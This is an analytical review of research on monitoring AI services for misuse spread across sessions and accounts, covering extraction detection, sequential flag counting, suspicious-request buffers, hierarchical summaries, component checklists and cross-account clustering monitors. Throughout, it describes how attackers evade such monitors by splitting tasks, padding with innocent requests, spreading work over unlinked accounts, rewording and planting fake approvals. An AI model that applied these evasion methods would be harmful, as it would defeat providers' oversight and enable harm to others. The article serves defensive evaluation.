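Near-copies are weaker evidence of testing in text than in pictures. Someone polishing a cover letter may send twenty versions of it in an afternoon. Thousands of people also ask a chatbot the same question in nearly the same words, while two strangers rarely submit the same photograph. If a chatbot kept a store of everyone's requests, as Blacklight does, it would keep matching people who have no connection.

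Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, applied the nearest-neighbour idea to language for one kind of probing. Their monitor, AdvGuard, protects system prompts (the hidden instructions that a business gives a model) from users who try to extract them piece by piece. It compares each request with the most similar earlier one in the same session and links the two if their embeddings are close enough. When a group of linked requests has an unusually high total similarity, a small neural network classifies whether the pattern of links looks like extraction. Nayan and colleagues added the network because similarity alone can flag honest users who rewrite a text or ask for clarification.

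In tests that mixed attacks with five kinds of harmless traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of up to 3.4%. These results are promising for a task that is narrow because every attempt to extract a hidden prompt has the same target. But if one case in 1,000 were an attack and AdvGuard caught them all with a 3.4% false positive rate, about 34 of every 35 flags would be false. AdvGuard also works only within a session, and the researchers exclude collusion across accounts.

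The evidence from real conversations is less encouraging. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, added simulated distillation campaigns to a log of about a million chat messages, spreading each campaign over 50 accounts no busier than a typical user's. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns. Khilar's own monitor, which looks for groups of accounts that share unusual requests, did much better on campaigns that focused on a narrow subject. But it also raised false alarms in about 80% of the weeks when an honest group ran a public set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, as a customer comparing models might. Khilar concluded that the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, not extraction. A monitor that looks for probing would probably raise similar false alarms about customers who check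 what a model refuses before buying it.

### Adding up weak evidence

A provider can count how often its filter flags an account instead of measuring similarity. A fixed limit, such as three flags a month, is unfair to heavy users, who collect more flags by chance. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also considers unflagged requests. It updates a running score after each request and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

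Suppose a filter flags 0.2% of an ordinary user's requests and 5% of a prober's (these rates are invented). A prober's request is 25 times as likely to be flagged, so each flag adds ln(25) = 3.22 to the score. An ordinary user's request is slightly more likely to go unflagged (99.8% against 95%), so each unflagged request adds ln(0.95/0.998) = −0.049. The monitor uses logarithms so that it can add these ratios instead of multiplying them.

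The alarm level depends on the error rates the provider will accept. If the provider wants to accuse no more than 0.01% of ordinary users and miss no more than 10% of probers, Wald's rule puts the alarm at ln(0.90/0.0001) = ln(9000), or about 9.1. Two flags add up to 6.44, which is never enough. Three flags and eleven unflagged requests give about 9.11, just enough to raise the alarm. If the third flag comes later than the fourteenth request, a fourth is needed.

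A prober's score rises by an average of 0.05 × 3.22 − 0.95 × 0.049, or about 0.114 per request, so it reaches the alarm threshold of 9.1 after about 80 requests on average. The true average is somewhat higher because the last flag usually pushes the score past the threshold. An ordinary user's score falls by about 0.043 per request. Halving the average evidence in each request doubles the wait before the alarm. Khilar uses the same reasoning to argue that imitating ordinary users delays detection but does not prevent it, as long as some difference remains.

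Even a target false-alarm rate of 0.01% allows many false alarms on a large service, such as 100 among a million ordinary users. If the service also has 50 users probing its limits and the test catches 45 of them, only about 31% of the alarms are correct.

Wald's test also clears a user whose score falls to a lower limit, here about −2.3, which takes 47 unflagged requests in a row. But a provider cannot clear anyone permanently, because an account may change hands or its owner may start probing later. The provider also cannot let the score fall indefinitely, because after 1,000 unflagged requests an account would stand at −49 and could collect 18 flags in a row without an alarm. A common remedy, CUSUM (cumulative sum), stops the score from falling below zero. However, each return to zero gives the account another chance of a false alarm, so the 0.01% target no longer covers the account's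 whole lifetime. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a test of this type to language models, but the test tracks successive pieces of text in a single prompt rather than a series of requests.

### Where the running score fails

The calculation assumes that flags are independent, but in practice one flag often makes the next more likely. If the filter flags a teacher's first question for a lesson on chemical weapons in the First World War, it will probably flag the follow-up questions too, because they concern the same subject. With independent flags, the chance that an ordinary user's next three requests all get flagged is 0.002³, or 8 in a billion. If each flag raises the chance of another to 50%, it is 1 in 2,000, which is 62,500 times as high. The provider could count a cluster of flags on one subject as a single flag,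 but it would then take longer to catch a prober, whose flags also cluster.

Honest users also differ in how often the filter flags their requests. With these numbers, the score rises on average for anyone flagged more than about 1.5% of the time. A toxicologist flagged 2% of the time would set off the alarm after roughly 570 requests without having done anything wrong. Flag rates also change over time, for instance when the provider makes its filter stricter. Khilar set a monitor's threshold using early weeks of traffic and left it unchanged. The monitor then fired in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, instead of the intended 1%.

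Counting flags can miss people who split a misuse task into smaller questions. Safety filters have trouble recognising the parts, so these people may have a flag rate close to an ordinary user's. Brown and colleagues (2025) also found that mixing in many innocent requests weakens a monitor that reads only a user's most recent ones, because the suspicious requests are no longer among those it reads.

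The test fails completely if a prober spreads the requests thinly enough across accounts. If 80 requests come from 40 accounts, each account sends two, and none can score more than 6.44. With 14 requests per account, each of the prober's accounts has about a 3% chance of collecting three flags. The provider might close the few accounts that do and never notice the rest.

A monitor that has linked the accounts can add their requests to a single score, which restores the original test. But a wrong link can hide a prober among ordinary users. The pooled score then rises on average only if the prober sends more than about 27% of the requests, and one prober in a proxy network with thousands of customers would send far less than that.

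### Monitoring batches of traffic

When the provider cannot link the accounts, it can still examine a batch of traffic, such as all the requests that reach a filter in an hour. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends batch-level monitoring because a defence that judges one interaction at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only across many. The institute gives banning accounts after repeated flags as a simple example. It tested OpenAI's filter using accounts exempt from bans, so the results do not include the effect of this additional protection.

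Suppose a service receives 100,000 ordinary requests an hour and its filter flags 200 of them. If the flags are independent, the hourly count will usually stay within about 30 of 200. If 5% of a prober's requests are flagged, sending 1,000 in an hour adds about 50 flags, which is enough to stand out even if every request comes from a different account. Sending 100 adds only about five, which is too few to notice.

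The number of flagged requests also varies in ordinary traffic. A news story about a poisoning could easily produce 50 extra flags from people who want to know how the poison works. To distinguish such a rise from probing, a reviewer would have to read the flagged requests and see whether they are many people's questions about one event or small variations on one question. Even then, the reviewer could not tell from the count which accounts belong to the prober.

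## Following one account over time

Once a provider has an account to examine, or several that it has linked, it can treat everything they sent as one history. The running score described earlier needs the least storage, only one number per account. Two other methods keep some of the content. In one, the monitor saves an account's most suspicious requests and a language model reads them together. In the other, a language model summarises every interaction and then summarises the summaries.

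Counting flags misses any harm the filter wasn't trained to recognise. The provider could have people read unflagged traffic instead, but Sumers and colleagues point out that there is far too much of it and that reading it raises privacy concerns. A count also leaves out what the flagged requests were about, so a crime writer whose three flagged requests concern three different novels gets the same score as someone whose three flagged requests are steps in one plan.

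### Keeping the most suspicious requests

A language model might distinguish the writer from the planner if it read the three requests together. Choosing which requests to show it is hard, because an account may have sent thousands.

A sequential monitor judges each new request together with everything before it in the conversation. Pramod and colleagues name a 2025 design by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues as a prominent example. This approach is well suited to detecting a task that someone splits up within one conversation, but it takes a lot of computation over a long history. If the monitor rereads everything from the start each time, 100 requests of equal length take as much reading as 5,050 single requests.

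Reading more can also make a monitor less accurate. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave the same Claude model three different views of a stream of messages: one session at a time, the full log in chronological order, and a buffer of the 50 fragments ranked most suspicious. Of the two sets of 54 scenarios, the first hid attacks among ordinary messages, and the second included attacks reworded so that no single session gave them away. When the model read single sessions or the full log, its recall fell by about half from the first set to the second, even though the full log was well within the length it could read at once. Recall held up on both sets only with the buffer. The test was small and used one family of models and first-draft instructions, but the result agrees with work by Arike and colleagues (2026), which Pramod and colleagues cite for the finding that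 monitors often do better when they are shown less. A full log also eventually becomes too long for any model to read at once, so the operator has to cut something, usually the oldest messages, where a slow attack would have begun.

Brown and colleagues (2025) had already tested a buffer of this kind. They needed questions that a strong model would refuse but a weak, unguarded model could not answer, so that an attacker would have a reason to split them up. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge into more dangerous ones, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed, taking agreement as a sign that the answer was right. Testing for refusals with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet reduced these to 1,227, and removing the questions that weaker models could answer left 50 in biology. (An appendix describes three rounds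 with 7,500 candidates in total, which does not match the 4,800.) They also made 15 questions on cybersecurity.

Splitting did help with the biology questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. A small open model got about 51% right by splitting the questions, putting the parts to GPT-5 and combining the replies.

The monitor scores each of a user's requests for harmfulness, using a version of Llama Guard that the researchers trained on such attacks, and keeps the 30 with the highest scores. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the 30 from most to least harmful and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses that user's later requests. The researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The innocent requests were questions on similar subjects that models answer freely,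 so they were harder to tell apart from the attacks than everyday traffic would be.

Judging the buffer instead of single requests raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. A buffer therefore seems to help most when the judge is good at working out how requests fit together. The method also needs little extra computation or storage, since it adds one model call and stores a few requests per user.

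An appendix gives the precision of both approaches when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the misuse.

| Share of an attacker's requests that are harmful | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Even in the buffer's best row, more than four in five flags are wrong. Brown and colleagues stress that its precision stays about the same as harmful requests become rarer, but this is hard to believe for the lower rows. If the table uses the same simulated histories, an attacker who sends one harmful request in 4,000 and has sent at most 400 requests in total will usually have sent no harmful ones. A monitor could catch 90% of such attackers only by flagging nearly everybody, and its precision would then equal the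 share of attackers in the test. The two columns may not be comparable either, since one method labels requests and the other labels users. The rise in AUC is better evidence that the buffer works.

### Summaries of summaries

A buffer still relies on the score of each request. Each click in a click farm scores close to zero, so none stands out as worth saving. Hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers and colleagues introduced in February 2025, avoids this problem by condensing every interaction. Anthropic developed it to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer.

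First, a language model reads one complete interaction, including any images. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces of words that models process). The model reduces it to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the model's exact instructions secret to make it harder for users to manipulate the summariser.

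Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt. In the second step, the model reads a batch of them, usually all from one user, and writes a report that breaks the activity down by type and analyses its potential harms. Suppose a user has Claude post 300 advertisements on an online marketplace. Each summary describes one ordinary listing, but the report can show that all 300 offer the same item under different sellers' names.

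The instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples of behaviour for each. The model assigns the activity to a tier, and Anthropic's staff use the tiers to decide which reports to read. Because each report cites representative interactions, a reviewer can check its claims against the original text before Anthropic warns or bans anyone.

Anthropic also told the model to flag clearly harmful behaviour that was not on its list. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. This is an advantage over counting flags from filters that each look for one known harm, but Sumers and colleagues do not report how many unlisted harms the system missed.

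To check the first step, Anthropic's staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from real use and internal tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for a decision about harm and 98% complete enough. At that rate, an account with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries that were not accurate enough. These errors would matter most if they fell on the few interactions that reveal what the user is doing.

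The reports on whole accounts were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable and say they measured precision and recall against the reviewers' decisions, but they give no figures. Recall is especially hard to establish this way because reviewers went back to the original requests only if a report suggested a breach, so they would not have checked the requests from an account with a reassuring report. Apart from known testers, the most harmful use the researchers found was a limited amount of advertising spam. That may mean that serious misuse was rare, or that the reports missed some of it.

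Anthropic continued to use the method. *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) describes using it for potentially harmful cyber activity as well as computer use, and to find automated influence operations. Anthropic uses a separate tool, Clio, to look for patterns across many users.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested the idea independently. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor, which agents carried out in an isolated environment. Four language models monitored agents built on nine models. On average, the monitors were right about 77% of the time. They did better on 52 openly malicious requests, such as one for instructions to make a drug, with accuracy ranging from 83% to 100%.

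The 77% figure, which the paper calls accuracy, is the share of harmful tasks that the monitors flagged. The paper gives no false positive rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The monitors also received the task instruction, which often stated the purpose outright, and the agent's written reasoning. When a monitor built on Claude 4 Sonnet had to judge an agent built on the same model without seeing the instruction or reasoning, its rate fell from 77% to 62%, though the lower figure leaves out tasks that the agent refused immediately. In one task, the agent copied a user's pictures into a folder named "upload". The monitor, which saw only the commands, classified this as harmless file management, but the agent had been instructed to transfer the pictures stealthily in preparation for stealing them.

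Tian and colleagues tried hierarchical summarisation with two monitors. It improved the monitors' results by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer one. They show this for only one agent, and each test covered a single task of at most 15 steps. The result supports summarising a long task before judging it, but it is much weaker evidence about months of activity on one account, where the purpose may not appear in any instruction.

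### Listing what an account has obtained

Buffers and summaries both require a monitor to decide what to keep before it knows what will turn out to matter. A login page is unremarkable until the same user asks for an email that imitates a bank. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, published in August, propose keeping a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the AI system produced, but not what the user claimed to want it for, and marks which components the user now has. If vⱼ is the list of marks from session j, with 1 for a component obtained and 0 otherwise, the account's inventory V is

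V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Suppose a phishing kit, a set of tools for stealing passwords, has three components: a page that records passwords, the text of an email and code for sending it. A session that produces the page gives (1, 0, 0). A session weeks later that produces the sending code gives (0, 0, 1). The inventory is then (1, 0, 1), or two components out of three. The monitor flags the account once its inventory includes a chosen fraction of the components for any attack. A reviewer can see which components the account has, and that list is easier to check or dispute than a score.

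Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 scenarios that mixed attacks with real ChatGPT conversations. All three used the same language model.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session on its own | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's inventory | 75.0% | about 95% |

Keeping any record across sessions mattered far more than the kind of record. If half the scenarios were attacks, the inventory caught only about five more attacks than the buffer, which is too few to rank the two methods. The high precision would fall in real traffic, where attacks are far rarer.

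A checklist covers only attacks that somebody has listed. Magnet would have missed the attempts to buy explosives ingredients unless an expert had already broken that plan into components, whereas Anthropic's summariser needed only a general instruction to look for harm. Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on just two kinds of attack, phishing and making an incendiary device.

### Padding and lost detail

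An attacker who expects monitoring can hide harmful requests among innocent ones. A buffer of the highest-scoring requests resists this padding better than a monitor that reads only the latest requests, though not completely. If one in 100 innocent requests scores higher than the harmful ones, 3,000 innocent requests will include about 30 that do, enough to fill a 30-request buffer. Brown and colleagues found that padding could still sharply increase the false positives of every classifier they tried. Isak and Dressman found that extra innocent sessions made little difference to any of their three monitors, but they did not test attackers who adapted to the defence.

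Copies of a suspicious message can also crowd out the rest of an attack. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times. The 20-message buffer's recall was 59% without copies and 64% to 71% with 5 to 15 copies. It fell to 44% with 20 copies and 43% with 25, probably because the copies could then fill the whole buffer. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73% throughout, because obtaining the same component again does not change the inventory. A provider could delete exact duplicates before filling a buffer, but reworded copies would be harder to remove.

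Summaries can lose evidence in a different way. A model that reduces 200,000 tokens to 300 drops more than 99% of the text, before anyone can tell which details the user's later requests will make important. "The user wrote a script that sends a newsletter" may be accurate and still omit that the sender's name was one letter away from a bank's. The second step then compresses the material again. Suppose 3 of an account's 300 interactions reveal a plan and the report mentions none of them. A reviewer would read a sample of the original interactions only if something else in the report had raised a concern, and a random sample of 20 would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the three.

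Because the monitor is a language model, the text it reads may also influence it. Azarafrooz warns that messages that are harmless in separate sessions can form an instruction to the monitor when it reads them together in a full log.

### Old evidence and shared accounts

If a monitor never deletes evidence, that evidence will eventually count against honest people. Isak and Dressman treat permanence as a strength because an attacker gains nothing by waiting. But suppose a web developer has a 5% chance each month of obtaining each of the three phishing components through normal work. If these chances are independent, the developer has about a 10% chance of having obtained all three components after one year and about a 60% chance after three years. The account would look increasingly dangerous even though the developer's behaviour had not changed.

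If components expired after three months, the developer's chance of holding all three at any given time would be about 0.3%, but an attacker could avoid detection by leaving more than three months between components. Any expiry period involves this tradeoff, and the right period depends on how long the components stay useful. A stolen password may stop working within days, while knowledge of chemistry lasts for years. A provider could also keep old evidence but use it only to decide which accounts a person should review, not to block accounts automatically.

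Shared accounts can produce the same false pattern much faster. At a small marketing agency with one account, a designer might build a login page for a client while a colleague writes a password-reset email and a third automates a mailing list. Within a week, the account holds everything on the phishing checklist, although nobody has asked for anything unusual and the pieces belong to different projects. Sharing can also hide misuse. If one employee of a large firm misuses the shared account ten times among thousands of routine requests, a report on the account may describe an ordinary business.

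Unless the business passes on a stable identifier for each user, a monitor cannot tell whether one person obtained all the components. Isak and Dressman tracked one user ID and left the problem of attackers with several accounts to future work. They suggest collecting evidence by payment method, device or IP address instead. This would make it harder to escape detection by opening new accounts, but it would also combine the activity of more people. For example, a checklist kept for an office's IP address would fill up faster than one for any single employee.

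## Comparing activity across accounts

A provider can learn little from one account's history if the actor has split a campaign among accounts that share no card, device or address. It can still compare the accounts' requests. Brown and colleagues (2026) built a stateful monitor that checks each new request against suspicious requests from all other accounts, quickly enough for the provider to refuse it while the user waits. The monitor looks for requests with related content, which may or may not come from the same actor.

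### From a score to a cluster

The monitor first has a language model score the new request for suspiciousness, as a stateless monitor would. Another model turns the request and the conversation so far into an embedding, e.

The monitor then looks for earlier requests on similar matters. It doesn't search through them one by one, because it has already sorted them into clusters, each with a centre that represents the typical embedding in the group. With M clusters and centres c₁ to c_M, it picks the cluster j* whose centre is closest to the new request:

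j* = arg max ⟨e, cⱼ⟩, for j = 1, …, M

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For embeddings scaled to the same length, a higher dot product means a closer match. If the best match falls below a set threshold, the monitor starts a new cluster with e as its centre. Otherwise, it adds the request to cluster j* and updates that cluster's centre. This method is called online clustering because the clusters change as each request arrives. The monitor also merges two clusters when requests repeatedly fit both.

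Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious requests, sorted by score and without exact copies. A second language model, the cross-context monitor, reads the top entries and decides whether to allow or refuse a new request in two cases. The first is when the new request has a high score, but not high enough for an outright refusal. The second is when the cluster has gathered enough evidence from several sessions, meaning that the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and k requests each exceed a minimum score. Requests that are neither refused outright nor sent to the monitor are allowed.

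Brown and colleagues publish the instructions for this second model. The model should treat a pattern across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and it should not refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities. However, the evidence identifies sessions, not people, so a security consultant working alone who opens a new session every morning to test a client's systems would supply evidence from five sessions in a working week. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

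### Five requests from five accounts

Suppose someone wants to collect money in the name of a real flood charity, here called Northgate Relief, and spreads the work over five accounts. The numbers here are invented. A stateless monitor would refuse requests that score 0.7 or more. A request joins a cluster if the dot product is at least 0.6. The second model steps in when the three highest scores in a cluster add up to more than 1.0 and each exceeds 0.3.

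| Account | Request | Score | Best dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write an appeal for donations to Northgate Relief | 0.10 | 0.38 (opens a new cluster) |
| 2 | Put new bank details on this copy of Northgate Relief's donation page | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Write a thank-you email to Northgate Relief's donors | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Lay out a receipt with Northgate Relief's registration number | 0.35 | 0.77 |
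| 5 | Draft a reply to donors who ask why Northgate Relief's website doesn't mention the appeal | 0.45 | 0.72 |

A stateless monitor would allow all five requests. In the stateful monitor, the three highest scores add up to only 0.80 after the fourth request. The fifth raises that total to 1.15, with three scores above 0.3, so the second model reads the requests together. The second model may well refuse the fifth request, but the other four accounts will already have their answers.

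The charity's own staff could send the same five requests while preparing a real appeal that isn't on the website yet. If the rest of the records also matched, no monitor could tell the two cases apart, as Sun and colleagues proved.

### The cost of each request

The most thorough approach would be to sort all stored transcripts into new clusters whenever a request arrives. According to Brown and colleagues, the computation this requires grows in proportion to dN², where d is the length of an embedding and N is the number of stored transcripts. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers and a million transcripts, a single request would take on the order of 10¹⁵ multiplications. Anthropic's Clio can cluster stored conversations because it works offline, but a live monitor has to finish before the user gets an answer.

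Comparing the new request with every stored transcript, without reclustering, costs O(dN), or about a billion multiplications. If the million transcripts form 5,000 clusters, comparing it only with the centres takes about 5 million. The full cost of a request in Brown and colleagues' monitor is

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

O(1) is the computation needed for the first model's score, which stays the same however much the monitor has stored. dM is for comparing the request with the M cluster centres, and M log M is for sorting the clusters by how well they match. C is the computation needed to call the second model, and q is 1 if the request triggers that call and 0 otherwise.

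Since q is usually 0, the response time stayed close to that of the stateless monitor for about 99% of requests. The remaining 1% had to wait for the second model. These delays would probably mostly affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. The comparison assumes the provider already runs a language model on every request. If it doesn't, even computing the first score would add a delay.

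### Fifty simulated campaigns

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated hacking campaigns. In each, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, planned the work and divided it among separate agents built on GPT-5.2, a stronger model. The monitor saw only what the GPT-5.2 agents received and did. On a set of hard security puzzles, the planner solved none by itself but 37% to 40% with the agents' help.

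The researchers mixed these conversations with benign ones from public collections, mostly coding-agent sessions and web chats. They used 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. The stateless and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
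|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Recall here is measured per campaign, so the monitor has 20 chances to catch a campaign spread over 20 conversations. The false positive rate is measured per benign conversation.

The stateful monitor did slightly better at both traffic levels, catching about 5 more campaigns out of 50 at the higher level. The stateless monitor did much better here than in the researchers' earlier test, where it caught attacks spread across sessions only about 20% of the time. The researchers do not reconcile the two results, which come from different tests and may reflect different thresholds.

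The extra traffic cannot explain the whole drop in recall between the two traffic levels. A stateless monitor assesses each conversation alone, so more benign traffic cannot make a particular attack harder for it to recognise. Its recall fell from 75% to 55% because the false positive rate was lower, and the stateful monitor's recall must have fallen partly for the same reason. The stateful monitor's advantage was 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower traffic level and about 11 at the higher one, so the table does not show it narrowing with more benign traffic, as Brown and colleagues report it does. Such narrowing is still plausible, because more innocent requests would land in the same clusters as the attack.

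The benefit is clearer at a more permissive setting. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused something in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch as many campaigns, the stateless monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations, more than twice the rate.

### How early the monitor caught them

When Brown and colleagues first compared attacks, the stateless monitor typically caught a single-session attack while the attacker was still gaining access. An attacker who spread the work over many sessions could complete essentially the whole break-in before the monitor detected it.

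With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, 25.4 harmful steps occurred before the first refusal under the stateful monitor at its 85.0% setting, compared with 37.2 under a stateless monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The claim that the stateful monitor catches attacks 30% earlier is based on this reduction of about 32%.

The claim needs care because the researchers give each missed campaign a count equal to its full length. A monitor that misses fewer campaigns therefore gets a better result even if it is no faster on the ones it catches. They label the measure TTD99, which suggests the 99th percentile of the time to detection. If so, the figure describes a missed campaign for both monitors, since each missed well over 1% of them, and it would not show how quickly the monitor stops a typical attack.

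### Two months of attacks by testers

Six testers attacked the monitor for two months and found two weaknesses. They could see which cluster each request joined, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again.

One problem was that the embedding depends partly on wording. When testers used different names or vocabulary for the same things, parts of one campaign could be assigned to neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. In the charity example, if the fourth request had been assigned to another cluster, the three highest scores left in the original cluster would have added up to 0.90, too low for a review. Brown and colleagues responded by assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of just one.

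The other weakness was that ambiguous requests stayed in the buffers too long, which made innocent users' later requests on the same subject look like part of a suspicious pattern. The researchers now remove duplicates, sort the buffer by score and give the second model only the most suspicious entries. They do not say how much either change improved the results.

Brown and colleagues had designed the monitor for split-up tasks, but in the exercise it unexpectedly caught jailbreaks too, because the testers kept reusing them in altered form. The variants fell into the same clusters, even under new user IDs, so the monitor had the earlier ones as evidence when it assessed each new one. As related activity accumulated in other sessions, the monitor flagged more requests. Within a single conversation, the flag rate rose early and then levelled off.

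Some testers tried to mislead the second model, for instance with fake approvals. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. These results are encouraging, but six colleagues working on the same exercises probably produced more similar attempts than six unconnected attackers would.

### What other designs keep

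*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares requests across a whole service without using any account data. Sun also led the study of unlinkable accounts. Magnet, Isak and Dressman's checklist monitor, keeps evidence across sessions but does not compare accounts. Two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing monitors) are also relevant. Azarafrooz used CSTM-Bench, from April 2026, to compare a 50-fragment buffer with a full log. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, from October 2026, covers single conversations.

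| Design or benchmark | What the monitor keeps | What it compares | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Cluster centres and suspicious requests | Requests from all accounts | 50 simulated campaigns in benign traffic |
| TwinGate | Two embeddings and a verdict for each request | Requests from all users, without account data | A tenth of a collection of 3.62 million requests |
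| Magnet | A checklist of components obtained | Sessions under one user ID | 336 scenarios |
| CSTM-Bench | The 50 most suspicious fragments, in the best-performing design | Sessions within one scenario | Two sets of 54 scenarios |
| Pramod and colleagues | At most the conversation so far | Messages within one conversation | About 6,200 synthetic transcripts |

### TwinGate

Parts of one harmful task may have little in common on the surface, so an ordinary embedding can place them far apart. TwinGate therefore uses two small neural networks. One produces an ordinary embedding, and the researchers trained the other to place parts of the same harmful task close together. During training, the second network tries to make the following quantity as small as possible for each harmful part:

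L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(z·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ/τ) ]

Here z is the embedding of the part, P is the set of other parts of the same task, and zₚ is the embedding of one part in P. The lower sum runs over all other requests in the training batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect L. L gets smaller when parts of the same task move closer together relative to everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the lower sum, so training pushes them away from the harmful ones without drawing them towards each other. The training data also included each harmful task in its original, undivided form, which gives the task's parts a common point to move towards.

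When a request arrives, TwinGate first checks the ordinary embeddings. If an earlier request was nearly identical, the new one gets the same verdict. Otherwise TwinGate checks the trained embeddings and blocks the request if any earlier one is close enough, even if the earlier one didn't look suspicious. In the paper's example, someone who plans to burn down a house for the insurance money asks separate questions about old wiring and overloaded circuits. Two worried homeowners might ask those questions too. If TwinGate wrongly blocks one of them, it will also block the next person who asks nearly the same thing.

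In tests, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2% per request. The 1.47% rate in Brown and colleagues' experiment is per conversation, so the two are not directly comparable. If errors are independent, 0.2% per request comes to about 2% for a conversation of 10 requests and nearly 10% for one of 50. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so an attacker had usually received one or two answers by then.

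TwinGate is fast because its networks are small. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, because one processor could hold only about 6 million past requests, or about an hour's worth at that rate. To save space, TwinGate can merge similar old entries and drop those that nothing has matched for a long time. Its accuracy held up when it kept one entry for every four requests, but fell sharply at one for every ten. A provider would therefore need either a lot of memory or to delete past requests sooner, which would help attackers who can wait between requests.

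TwinGate also became more effective after failed attempts, because the attacker's blocked requests stayed in memory and made later ones easier to recognise. This cut a simulated attacker's success rate from 99% against an undefended model to about 9%. An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded 18% of the time. But when Sun and colleagues later included TwinGate among the ten policies in their study of unlinkable accounts, none of the ten stopped the attacks within the limits on false blocks.

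### Magnet and CSTM-Bench

Isak and Dressman also measured how much an attacker gains from starting a new session for each part of a task. Across nine models, attacks obtained at least half of the required components in 18.7% of runs when the parts were in a single request, 26% when they were spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when they were in separate sessions. Some models, including GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. The average increase is still a reason to keep evidence after a session ends, and all three monitors that work across sessions do this in some form.

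Magnet's own test is weaker evidence of how it would do against other attackers. The attacks and the checklists came from the same project, so the checklists may fit these attacks better than they would fit another person's way of splitting the work. The comparison cases appear to have included failed attacks as well as ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so flagging a failed attack may have counted as an error, even though a provider would probably want to know about somebody who tried to build a phishing kit and failed.

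Azarafrooz handled the innocent cases more carefully in CSTM-Bench. Each set has 26 attack scenarios, one for each type of attack, along with 14 plainly innocent scenarios and 14 that only look like attacks. The lookalikes include a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request for approval, and an instruction split between two agents for legitimate reasons. Each scenario has a written policy for the AI agent's role, such as customer support or software maintenance, that makes clear what counts as a violation. Reporting false alarms on the lookalikes separately is useful because a monitor that looks for patterns is most likely to make mistakes on them. But with only 14 lookalikes, a single false alarm changes the rate by 7 percentage points.

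Recall fell by about half on the second set partly because of how Azarafrooz built that set. On the first set, the monitor that read one session at a time caught all 26 attacks, so detecting them did not require comparing sessions. For the second set, a language model reworded the sessions this monitor had flagged to try to get them past it, so the test was designed to lower that monitor's recall. The more informative result is that the monitor with the full log lost about as much recall, even though it could read all the sessions together.

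CSTM-Bench also combines detection and running costs in one score:

CSTM = 0.7 × F₁ + 0.3 × S

F₁ is high only if the monitor catches most attacks before their final harmful action and raises few false alarms. S measures how little the buffer changes from one check to the next. A stable buffer saves money because a language model can reuse its earlier computation on unchanged text. However, a monitor that never changed its buffer and caught nothing would still score 0.3 overall, so F₁ is more useful for judging detection.

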